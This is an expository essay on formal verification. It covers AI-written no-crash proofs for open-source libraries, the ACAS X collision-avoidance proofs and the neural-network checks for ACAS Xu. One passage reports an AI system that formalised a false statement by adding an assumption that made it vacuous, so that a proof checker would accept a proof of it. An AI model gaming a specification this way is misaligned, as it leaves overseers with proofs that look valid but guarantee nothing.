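The seL4 kernel has long been the standard example of how much work it takes to prove code correct. Kleppmann (2025) recounts in *Prediction* that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for every line of code. Kleppmann expected language models to change this. A model may write nonsense, but a proof checker, which is a small and well-tested program, rejects any invalid proof, so the model has to try again.

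In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs that the company and the start-up Theorem had produced for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote the proofs, and the work took a few weeks. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on many generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. The team extended this check from the inputs tried to all possible inputs, and Claude had to prove that none would cause a crash.

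According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as writing outside the memory set aside for it) or a failed assertion. This applies to a single-threaded program with all its code in one file, running on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. The proofs do not cover problems with several threads, code loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware.

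Those conditions exclude many real uses of the same libraries. Most desktop computers and servers have x86 processors, for example, and a web server normally runs many threads. Claude also found and patched bugs, hundreds of them according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude changed the code, the proof applies to the patched version, so it doesn't protect anyone who still runs the old one.

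Unlike the seL4 proof, the library proofs mostly show only that the code doesn't crash, so an image decoder that turned every photograph black could pass. The team did prove more in some cases, for instance that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things when they call something formally verified, as these two projects illustrate.

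The proofs have not become shorter. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, and around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. But a model writes the proofs and a computer checks them, so nobody has to spend years on either task.

When proofs take less work to produce, they can also rest on fewer assumptions. Because Claude worked on compiled programs, the proofs don't depend on the compiler being free of bugs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for the more common x86 processors that covers a Linux process from start to finish. Approaches like these can bring the proof closer to what the machine runs and leave less unproved code of the kind in which Fonseca and colleagues found bugs.

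### Choosing the specification and the assumptions

For a case like Ariane 5, the main benefit of faster proofs would be that engineers could repeat them. When a proof takes years, a team has a strong reason to reuse it unchanged for the next rocket. When it takes weeks, the team can redo it for each new trajectory, or find out how large the horizontal bias may get before the software fails. Someone still has to supply the trajectory, and the Ariane partners left it out because they believed the software didn't need it, not because proofs took too long.

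The no-crash property is also too weak for a rocket. Trying to prove it for the inertial units would have exposed their overflow if the specification had allowed all inputs. But the on-board computer kept running while it steered the rocket to destruction, so it satisfied the property throughout the flight. A specification would have to refer to the rocket's actual attitude to rule out that behaviour.

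Software that AI systems write and verify can have the same kind of gap as the verified servers. The blog kirancodes.me describes lean-zip, an implementation of zlib that ten AI agents built and verified in the proof language Lean without human help. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a test of 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application's own code, but it found two bugs in code the proofs did not cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

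AI can write both specifications and proofs, but a proof checker can't verify that a specification is the right one. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects examples of specifications that were wrong. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have an interest in the point. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that uses a published protocol called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading language models, such specifications scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

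In another of their examples, researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false statement to formalise: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The system added an assumption about the input, that x is a non-negative whole number. No such x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formalised statement covers no cases, and a proof checker will accept a proof of it. The specification for Ariane's inertial units had a milder form of the same defect, because it omitted the inputs that would have shown the problem. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which specifications written by language models left out assumptions about inputs or accepted wrong outputs. Other language models reviewed these specifications and missed a quarter of the faults.

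One way to check a specification is to compare it with the thing it describes. In the same project as the library proofs, Anthropic's team generated an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. That description might have been wrong, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. This kind of check is practical because a computer can easily run CPython millions of times. Engineers can't fly a rocket or an aircraft that often, so they need another way to check the environment model that a proof about flight relies on.

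## Proving an aircraft collision-avoidance system safe together with its flight dynamics (ACAS X)

ACAS X tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close. Proving that this advice is safe requires a model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes such a model, proves which advice is safe in it, and compares the result with the advice the real system gives.

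### A table of scores

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing its first onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, in the 1970s, after a series of mid-air collisions. TCAS has prevented many more, but in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. ACAS X is the FAA's complete redesign of TCAS for more crowded skies. Jeannin and colleagues studied a revision called run 13 of ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft.

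The aircraft carrying ACAS X is the ownship, and the other aircraft is the intruder. ACAS X must prevent a near mid-air collision, in which the two come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time. The space the intruder must stay out of is shaped like a hockey puck, 1,000 ft across and 200 ft thick, centred on the ownship. ACAS X never advises a pilot to turn. For an encounter with one intruder, it has 16 vertical advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" and "do not climb", and otherwise reports "clear of conflict".

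It chooses between them by looking up the situation in a table of scores. To compute the table, the designers estimated how likely each aircraft is to climb, descend or turn, with and without an advisory. They gave a near mid-air collision a large negative value and each advisory a small one, and an optimisation program worked out which choice has the best expected value in each situation. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the stored scores and corrects the result for matters such as nearness to the ground. (Researchers later trained neural networks to replace tables of this kind.)

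Advisories carry a small penalty because a pilot who hears too many warnings may start to ignore them. The designers therefore accepted slightly more risk in some situations in exchange for fewer warnings. No table could prevent every near mid-air collision, since two aircraft may already be too close to avoid each other.

The table at the core of ACAS X defines 29,212,664 interpolation regions, far too many for a direct proof. So Jeannin and colleagues first worked out a safe region for each advisory without using the table. A safe region is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near mid-air collision.

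### The formula, line by line

Two aircraft and their advisories form a hybrid system, because the advisories change in jumps while the positions change continuously. Differential dynamic logic is a language for stating and proving facts about such systems. It combines the commands of a simple programming language with differential equations. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs written in it.

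Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, give the formula that they proved for a pilot who responds at once. With ACAS X's figures in place of the symbols, and for climbing advisories only, it comes to this:

```
1   Safe(r, h, v, u)  →
2   [ ( ( ?true  ∪  ( u := ∗ ; ?Safe(r, h, v, u) ) ) ;
3       a := ∗ ;
4       { r′ = −c,  h′ = −v,  v′ = a   &   v ≥ u  or  a ≥ g/4 }
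5     )∗ ]
6   ( |r| > 500  or  |h| > 100 )
```

Here *r* is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, *c* is the speed at which that distance shrinks, and *h* is the intruder's height above the ownship, with lengths in feet and times in seconds. The ownship climbs at rate *v* relative to the intruder and accelerates upwards at *a*. The advised climb rate is *u*, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

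Line 1, the precondition, requires the encounter to start inside the safe region of the current advisory, because no advice can help two aircraft that are already too close.

The square bracket that opens on line 2 and closes on line 5 means "after every possible run of the program inside". On line 2, ACAS X either keeps its advisory (the test "true" always passes) or picks any new climb rate. The question mark before "Safe" marks a test, and the logic discards every run that fails it, so ACAS X can choose any new advisory that passes the safe-region test.

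On line 3 the pilot picks any acceleration. In the physics on line 4, the distance shrinks at the closing speed, the height difference changes with the climb rate, and the climb rate changes with the acceleration. The condition after the "&" requires that, throughout the motion, the ownship is either already climbing at the advised rate or accelerating upwards at a quarter of *g* or more. The pilot must therefore comply, but may climb harder than advised.

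The star on line 5 repeats everything any number of times, so the advice and the pilot's response can keep changing. Line 6 is the postcondition that there is no near mid-air collision. The motion on line 4 may stop at any moment, so a proof that line 6 holds at the end of every run also proves it holds throughout the run.

As long as the pilot complies, the safe region is an invariant, like the braking robot's stopping condition. The researchers proved the formula with symbols in place of 500, 100 and *g*/4, so the theorem also holds for other values, and an engineer can substitute the figures for a new aircraft. Nobody did the equivalent for the Ariane 4 software when it was reused on Ariane 5.

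### How far away "climb" is safe

The definition of the safe region for "climb at 1,500 ft/min" (25 ft/s) starts from the lowest path the advisory permits. On this path the ownship accelerates upwards at exactly *g*/4, about 8 ft/s², until it climbs at 25 ft/s, and then holds that rate. A pilot who climbs harder ends up higher, so every permitted path lies on or above this one. If the intruder is always below or to the side of a puck that moves along the lowest path, no permitted path can lead to a near mid-air collision. There is no matching guarantee for an intruder above the path, because the advisory allows the pilot to climb into it.

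Suppose both aircraft fly level at the same altitude and close at 800 ft/s, about 545 mph. The ownship needs 3.1 s to reach a climb rate of 25 ft/s and gains 39 ft in that time. After that, its total height gain *t* seconds after starting to climb is 25*t* − 39 ft, which reaches the necessary 100 ft at about 5.55 s. By then the aircraft are 4,440 ft closer, and they must still be 500 ft apart. The advisory is therefore safe only if they start more than about 4,940 ft apart.

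Pilots take time to react, and the ACAS X specification allows them 5 s. If the ownship flew level during that time, the required distance would grow by 4,000 ft to about 8,940 ft. But in the model, the pilot can do anything during the delay, up to a limit on acceleration, and the worst case is a pilot who has just begun to descend. With a limit of *g*/3, the ownship is 134 ft lower after 5 s and descending at 54 ft/s. It keeps descending for several seconds after the pilot starts to comply, and does not get 100 ft above the intruder until nearly 30 s after the advisory. The required distance is then about 24,300 ft, or 4.6 miles.

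So most of the extra distance comes from what the pilot might do during the delay rather than from the delay itself. Jeannin and colleagues concede that assumptions like this may be unrealistic when the limit is set high, at *g*/2. Such assumptions make the guarantee stronger, but they also rule out advice that would be safe with almost any real pilot.

The definition refers to every moment of the path, and a computer can't check infinitely many moments for each entry in a huge table. The researchers therefore worked out by hand which corner or side of the puck marks the edge of the safe region at each stage, and turned this into ordinary inequalities. For an intruder far enough away that the ownship has reached 25 ft/s by the time they meet, the test is

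25(r − 500) > c × (h + 100 + (25 − v)²/(g/2))

which gives 4,940 ft for the example above. They then proved in KeYmaera X that the inequalities describe exactly the same region as the original definition. Having both versions paid off, because the definition made the safety proof much easier and the inequalities made the comparison with the table possible.

### Comparing the safe regions with the real table

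The table stores scores for 648,591,384,375 situations, one for each combination of 101 distances, 187 closing speeds, 37 angles, 45 height differences, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft and 33 states of the previous advisory. The researchers checked every situation, which for the 2016 paper took about eight days on a cluster of ten 48-core computers.

With a pilot delay of 3 s, Jeannin and colleagues found about 15 billion counterexamples (2.3% of the total), in which the table's choice fails the safe-region test although some other advisory would pass. They describe the remaining 97.7% as "safe or unresolvable". This includes situations where no advisory passes, so the share they proved safe is lower. The 2016 paper gives separate counts of safe and unresolvable situations for the roughly 196 billion in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". With a 3 s delay and a limit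 of *g*/3, 15.0 billion of these were counterexamples and 11.6 billion were unresolvable, so the table's advice was provably safe in about 86%.

These percentages don't measure the chance of an accident, because the designers spaced the stored situations more closely where danger is greater, and real aircraft get into some of these situations far more often than others.

In one counterexample, the ownship climbs at 3,000 ft/min towards an intruder that is 4,000 ft away, 1,200 ft higher and descending at the same rate. The horizontal gap closes at 180 ft/s. If neither pilot did anything, the aircraft would reach the same altitude after 12 s, still more than 1,800 ft apart, and the ownship would then pass about 1,000 ft above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off 155 ft above the starting height, and the intruder passes 67 ft below about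 22 s after the advisory. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began to improve that part.

The ACAS X team had independently found similar behaviour by simulating encounters, so discovering it did not require a proof. Simulation can also include details of real flights that the model leaves out, though it can't cover every path the model allows.

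The near miss also happens only if ACAS X leaves its advisory unchanged for those 22 s, although it can issue a new one every second. The designers objected that this made many of the counterexamples false alarms. ACAS X often deliberately starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the danger grows.

In response, Jeannin and colleagues defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. They calculated the highest and lowest positions the ownship could reach before the next advisory takes effect, and required that the strongest advisory in either the same or the opposite direction would still be safe from there. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

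In one remaining case, both aircraft are descending, the ownship at 2,000 ft/min and the intruder, 300 ft above it, at 3,000 ft/min. They are 1,500 ft apart horizontally and closing slowly, at 90 ft/s. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. If the pilot takes 5 s to comply, and a further advisory takes effect 2 s after that, no follow-up advisory helps. By then it is too late to climb, and the steepest descent ACAS X can advise is 2,500 ft/min, so the intruder keeps gaining on the ownship from above. An initial advisory of "Do not descend" would have been safeable.

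The comparison doesn't cover situations that fall between the stored ones. ACAS X interpolates there, and an advisory can score best in the middle of a cell even though it is best at none of the corners. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. They also discussed with the developers how to build the safe regions into ACAS X, for instance by checking each advisory in flight and replacing any that fails.

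### What the model assumes about the other aircraft

The theorem depends on several assumptions about the environment. ACAS X has the exact position and speed of both aircraft. The pilot complies within the stated delay and with the stated acceleration. Neither aircraft turns, and the intruder keeps a constant speed and a constant rate of climb or descent. There is only one intruder, and it has no collision-avoidance system.

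Jeannin and colleagues justify assuming straight flight paths by saying that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. That is true in general, but a pilot who sees another aircraft approaching has good reason to change course. If the intruder also carries ACAS X, the system may even advise its pilot to climb or descend. The assumption that pilots follow advisories can fail too. A pilot who gets conflicting advice, as happened before the Überlingen collision, might follow the controller instead, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

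*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removed the assumption that the intruder never manoeuvres. It modelled the encounter as a hybrid game, a hybrid system in which two players make independent choices. The ownship chooses an acceleration. The intruder may then change its own vertical acceleration, within a limit *m*, any number of times before the ownship chooses again. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the ownship has to choose without knowing what the intruder will do.

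The ownship can win by accelerating at *g*/4 + *m* in the advised direction. Even if the intruder accelerates in the same direction at its maximum, *m*, the ownship's acceleration relative to it is at least *g*/4. The safe region from the earlier proof still applies because it depends only on relative height and speed.

This result covers more intruders, but its guarantee about the pilot is weaker. The 2016 theorem holds for every way of complying with a safe advisory, whereas the game theorem guarantees only that the pilot has some way to avoid the collision. A pilot who responds with only the *g*/4 acceleration assumed in ACAS X may not avoid a manoeuvring intruder. The game models also omit the pilot's reaction time, which raised the required distance in the earlier example from under 5,000 ft to over 24,000 ft.

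In the version of the game that allows follow-up advisories, the ownship's greatest acceleration must exceed *g*/4 + 2*m*, where *m* is the limit on the intruder's acceleration. With the usual figure of *g*/2 for the ownship, *m* must be less than *g*/8. Pilots following an ACAS X advisory are expected to accelerate at *g*/4 or more, so on these figures the theorem doesn't cover an intruder that is following one. Two ACAS X systems can coordinate their advice, which ought to make the intruder's manoeuvre helpful, but that would need its own proof.

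A separate theorem covers an intruder that varies the closing speed, by turning or speeding up, between zero and a known maximum. In the level-flight example, the ownship needs a distance of only about 1,600 ft if the intruder always closes at 200 ft/s. If the closing speed might rise to 800 ft/s, the ownship needs the full 4,940 ft from the start. The theorem assumes that the intruder does not turn round and chase the ownship, and Cleaveland and colleagues left the combination of horizontal manoeuvres with follow-up advisories for later work.

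### Why people had to find the proof

No algorithm can correctly determine, for every hybrid system, whether it is safe. *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1995) showed that this is true even for quite simple kinds. Reachability, the question of whether a system can ever get into a given state, is undecidable for a finite-state machine with some clocks and a single stopwatch, which is a clock that the machine can pause. Undecidable means that no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. A model with accelerating aircraft is more complicated than such a machine.

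Their result rules out a single method that works for every system, but a particular system may still have a proof that someone can find. For ACAS X, people supplied the safe region, which was the difficult part, and a computer checked that it worked. The logic suits this division of labour because it can prove every true invariant of a differential equation, and disprove every false one, if the invariant is written in ordinary arithmetic over the real numbers, according to the *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019). *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) shows that the logic can prove facts about hybrid systems exactly as well as facts about differential equations, so the jumps between advisories add no further obstacle. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) proves that every true reachability property has a proof in the logic if it is robust,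 which roughly means that a small enough disturbance would not make it false.

Even when a proof exists, it can be hard to find or slow to check. The standard method for deciding whether statements about real numbers are true can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, and the ACAS X proofs had 18. Most of the effort went into simplifying the arithmetic by hand until a computer could handle it.

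Some of this work is now much faster. In *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*, Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin (2022) estimate that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human effort. Their program derives the inequalities for the ACAS X safe region from the flight path in 0.57 s. It does not yet produce a proof that KeYmaera X can check, although they did prove that their general method is correct.

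When engineers change a system that has been proved safe, they normally have to prove the new version safe from the beginning. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) uses an extended form of the logic that lets them instead prove that the new version does nothing the old one couldn't do, so the safety proof carries over. Prebet and Platzer tried this on the ACAS X formula, replacing the original definition of the safe region with the inequalities. Transferring the theorem by hand had taken more than 200 proof commands, and the new method took 16.

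They also started with a car that senses its position continuously, which is easy to prove safe but impossible to build, and converted its proof into one for a car that checks its position only at intervals. The resulting condition for accelerating has the same form as the one Mitsch and colleagues found for their ground robots, including the extra distance for the time between checks.

The method can transfer a proof to a more efficient test or a more cautious controller, but it can't directly handle a change that adds new behaviour. To model an intruder that turns, or a pilot who ignores the advisory, engineers still have to find a new safe region and prove that it works.

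## Collision-avoidance networks checked alone and in flight (ACAS Xu)

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. It turns the aircraft left or right, whereas the version for crewed aircraft tells the pilot to climb or descend. For an early prototype, researchers proposed replacing its large table of scores with neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of individual networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. Both groups worked on the same design, so their results allow an unusually direct comparison between a guarantee about a network alone and one about the network in flight.

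### From one table to 45 networks

The networks approximate the table's advice in about a thousandth of the space. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of two inputs that take only a few values. The previous advisory has five possible values ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation has nine, from 0 to 100 seconds.

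The other five inputs are continuous: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of both aircraft. Once a second, the system selects the network for the current combination, runs it on these five numbers and issues the advisory with the best score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. Each network has six layers of 50 units, 300 in all, which is tiny by modern AI standards.

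Jeannin and colleagues could check the table for crewed aircraft one stored situation at a time. A network instead computes an answer for any combination of distances, angles and speeds. There are too many combinations to check individually, so a guarantee about the network needs a proof.

### How to prove something about a network

Katz and colleagues built a solver called Reluplex for such proofs. One property they checked was that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. Like other model-level properties, this property concerns only a single input and its output.

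The networks consist of rectified linear units. Such a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. A toy network with one input *x*, between 0 and 4, and two units is enough to show how a proof works:

a = max(0, x − 1)

b = max(0, 3 − x)

Suppose the output, a + b − 1, is the score for turning minus the score for "clear of conflict". The network then advises a turn whenever the output is positive. To prove that it always advises a turn, one looks for a counterexample, an *x* for which the output is zero or less.

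A quick attempt is to bound each unit separately. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 3, so the output lies between −1 and 5. This is true but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for both units being zero at once. The remedy is to split the problem into cases, according to which units are on:

- If both are on, the output is (x − 1) + (3 − x) − 1 = 1.
- If only *a* is on, *x* is at least 3, and the output is x − 2, which is at least 1.
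- If only *b* is on, *x* is at most 1, and the output is 2 − x, which is again at least 1.
- Both can be off only if *x* is at most 1 and also at least 3, which is impossible.

No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for all the infinitely many values of *x*.

Tools differ in how they organise this search. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, give each unit a switch δ that is either 0 or 1. If *z* is the unit's weighted sum, and *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then four inequalities describe the unit exactly:

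output ≥ 0,  output ≥ z,  output ≤ u × δ,  output ≤ z − l × (1 − δ)

When the switch δ is 1, the inequalities force the unit's output to equal *z*, and when δ is 0, they force it to be zero. A standard optimisation program then searches for inputs and switch settings that satisfy every unit's inequalities but break the property. If there are none, the property holds. A network of 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) switch settings, so the program is practical only if it can rule out huge groups of settings at once.

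The property about an intruder straight ahead requires a turn, but not necessarily one that avoids the intruder, and it doesn't cover an intruder approaching from behind. It also applies only to a single decision. A second later both aircraft have moved, and the system decides again, possibly with a different network.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the whole system was safe. They counted a state as unsafe if the aircraft were within 500 ft of each other horizontally and had no vertical separation. A flight had to begin with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft (11.5 miles) apart, where the system doesn't yet act.

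There are far too many possible starting states to follow each one forwards, so they worked backwards from the collisions. Only relative positions matter, so they could assume that the intruder ends at a fixed point, flying east. They divided all the unsafe states into 1,267,200 groups by the ownship's position and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and whether the aircraft were flying level or closing vertically.

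For each group, the program calculates where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, given the advisory then in force. It runs the networks on those earlier positions and keeps only the ones from which the system would have issued that advisory. Then it goes back another second and repeats. If no positions are left, nothing can lead to that group of collisions. If the search gets back to aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, it has found a complete flight that ends in a collision.

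Bak and Tran rounded the state before passing it to the networks, so the networks receive only a finite number of different inputs and the program can run them on every relevant one. In the first attempt, they rounded positions to 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees, but the aircraft themselves still move continuously. The program needs no case-splitting of the kind shown above, so it works for a network of any size or type.

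The rounded system differs slightly from the original, so whenever the search found a collision, Bak and Tran simulated the same encounter with the original, unrounded networks. If the aircraft missed each other, they halved one of the rounding steps and searched again. They proved that this process ends by either proving the rounded system safe or finding a collision in the original.

All of this assumes conditions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship obeys each advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Real flights are harder, so a collision under these conditions is strong evidence against the networks, while a proof of safety would be much weaker evidence for them.

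### A turn into the intruder's path

The first attempt found collisions in the original system, usually in less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder approached a slow ownship from the front and side. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggested that a longer range might solve this but would probably require retraining the networks.

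Bak and Tran found another case more worrying. The ownship is flying at 114 ft/s (78 mph), and the intruder is coming up behind it at 1,100 ft/s (750 mph). The ownship is about 2,200 ft to the left of the intruder's line of flight and moving away from that line. The starting positions and speeds they list imply that the aircraft would pass about 4,250 ft apart if neither turned.

For the first seven seconds the advisory is "clear of conflict". Then, with the intruder still more than 10 miles behind, it changes to "weak right", which turns the ownship back towards the intruder's path. The system continues to issue right-turn advisories, some weak and some strong, for the next 54 seconds. By then the ownship has turned through almost 90 degrees, and the intruder is 254 ft away.

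Few civil aircraft fly at 750 mph, but both speeds lie within the range for which the designers trained the networks. Developers commonly judge such systems by simulating many encounters and counting the near mid-air collisions with and without the system. The case also shows that a system can do well by this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

A third collision, after 159 seconds, probably came from how the inputs represent angles. An intruder directly behind the ownship is at both +180 and −180 degrees. As the intruder crossed behind the ownship, the input angle jumped from one of these values to the other, and the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one. A model-level proof that small changes to the inputs never alter the advice could easily miss this, because the two values are numerically as far apart as angles can be.

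None of these collisions contradicts what Katz and colleagues proved. In the tail chase the intruder was behind the ownship, where the property about an intruder straight ahead doesn't apply. It would be hard to write a single-input property that forbids the tail chase, because no single advisory caused it. A one-second weak right turn moves the ownship very little, and with 10 miles to spare it is harmless if the next advisory corrects it.

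Bak and Tran's result concerns an early prototype and is not direct evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu. They also tested the networks and not the original table, so it remains unclear whether the compression introduced these faults or the table already had them.

### The proof for fast aircraft, and what simulation missed

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore repeated the search with an ownship that always flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, and with finer rounding of 250 ft and 50 ft/s, and found no collisions. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes.

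The proof applies only to the rounded system. The original networks receive exact inputs, and they might give different advice for two states that the rounding treats as the same. One solution is to install the rounded version in the aircraft, so that the proof covers the system in use. Bak and Tran thought this might appeal to the authorities who certify aircraft, although performance would usually be slightly worse. A network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, so the designers would get back some of what made the original table easy to check, without having to store the table.

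The proof has other limits. Few unmanned aircraft fly at 1,000 ft/s (about 680 mph). The analysis also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second, and two aircraft approaching each other at 2,200 ft/s could cross the entire 1,000-ft-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran point out that existing methods could extend the analysis to the time in between. The result is also sensitive to speed, since the proof failed with the ownship at 950 to 1,000 ft/s, and the search found a collision in the original system at 964 ft/s.

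They also simulated encounters with random starting conditions, under the same favourable assumptions, to find out whether ordinary testing would have revealed these problems. They used batches of 1.5 million runs, the number earlier researchers had used to evaluate the networks, and repeated each batch 100 times. In level flight, a batch contained about 17 unsafe runs on average, or one in 88,000. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, or seven unsafe runs in 150 million, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none.

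These figures show which failures random testing tends to miss, though, like the percentages for the ACAS X table, they don't measure the risk in real airspace. In the unsafe level-flight simulations, the intruder averaged 998 ft/s and the ownship 133 ft/s, and no ownship flew faster than 452 ft/s. The backward search found a level-flight collision with the ownship at 882 ft/s. An engineer with only the simulations might have concluded that any ownship faster than about 450 ft/s was safe.

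### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

Bak and Tran's backward search stops when it runs out of earlier states or reaches a valid start. In theory it could run forever, though they never saw this happen. Akintunde and colleagues proved that some such risk is unavoidable, because no algorithm can determine, for every neural network and every environment, whether the two together will ever reach a given kind of state.

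The proof shows that a network and its environment can together imitate any computer program. Two real numbers in the environment's state store the program's memory in their digits, and each turn of the loop carries out one step of the program. The loop reaches a certain state exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can determine whether that happens for all programs. The construction needs only very simple formulas that rectified linear units can compute. Either the network or the environment can do all the computation while the other does almost nothing.

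Like the earlier result by Henzinger and colleagues for hybrid systems, this result rules out a method that works for every system, but a proof for a particular system may still be possible. The construction also depends on numbers with unlimited digits.

The question becomes answerable when the number of steps is fixed. One can then write out the loop as a chain, with a copy of the network and of the environment for each step, and apply the inequalities for rectified units to the whole chain. This method gives no false alarms and misses no violations within that number of steps.

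Akintunde and colleagues tried this on a related system, VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend and uses nine networks of 100 units. In their test, the intruder was about 130 ft below a descending ownship, 25 seconds before the two would meet horizontally. Each second, the pilot could respond with any of three accelerations. With an initial descent rate of 19.5 ft/s, the ownship stayed more than 100 ft above the intruder at each of the next six one-second steps, whatever the pilot chose. At 22.5 ft/s, it could come within 100 ft by the third second. It would still have 22 seconds to climb away before the two met horizontally, so this isn't yet a collision.

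The proof for the fifth second took about two and a half minutes, and the sixth took 13 minutes. Each further second triples the number of possible sequences of pilot responses, so this method could not realistically cover all 25 seconds. Bounded checks are good at finding errors that appear soon after the start, but proving that a system is safe indefinitely requires an invariant.

### Closed-loop verification in 2025 and 2026

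Most tools for verifying a neural controller calculate the reachable set forwards in time and, at each step, replace the exact set with a simpler one that contains it. The extra states in that set produce more extra states at the next step, and after many steps the set may overlap the unsafe region even if the real system never enters it.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to limit this growth by calculating forwards from the start for most of the run and backwards from the unsafe states for the last few steps. The system is safe if the forward set stays clear of the unsafe states and never meets the backward set. For a simple car model whose network had roughly 1,000 units, this cut the time for a safety proof from 49 minutes to 7. On the easiest of the three test systems, the backward calculation took more time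 than it saved.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a branch-and-bound tool. It replaces each curved function in the network and the equations of motion with straight lines above and below it, and calculates bounds on the state at every step. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem in two and tries each half, as in the toy proof above. It can split the range of starting states, the range of states at a later step, or the on and off cases of a unit in the network.

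CLIPPER was compared with five other tools on the 12 neural-controller problems from the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification software. The problems are based on nine systems. The table shows a selection of them, with the fastest tool's time for each.

| Problem | Variables in the system's state | Units in the network's hidden layers | Steps | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
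| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 300 | 20 | Proved in 0.7 s |
| Simple car | 4 | 500 | 50 | Proved in 13 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 192 | 30 | Proved in 2.4 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 220 | 20 | Property false; reachable states bounded in 15 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | No tool succeeded |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | No tool succeeded |

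CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, and the next best tool, CORA, solved eight. CLIPPER proved the property in six of the eight problems where it is true. In the other four problems, the property is false, and "solved" means only that the tool bounded the reachable states.

By late 2026 these tools could produce proofs for controllers with a few hundred units and systems with up to six state variables, over a few dozen steps. Each ACAS Xu network would fit within those limits. But the competition problems start from narrow ranges. The simple car, for example, starts within a square 0.05 units wide, almost 10 units from its goal, with its heading known to within 0.01 radians. Bak and Tran, by contrast, had to allow for intruders from every direction, at every speed up to 1,200 ft/s, and for switches between 45 networks. The comparison also used discrete-time versions of the problems, so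 the proofs don't cover what happens between time steps.

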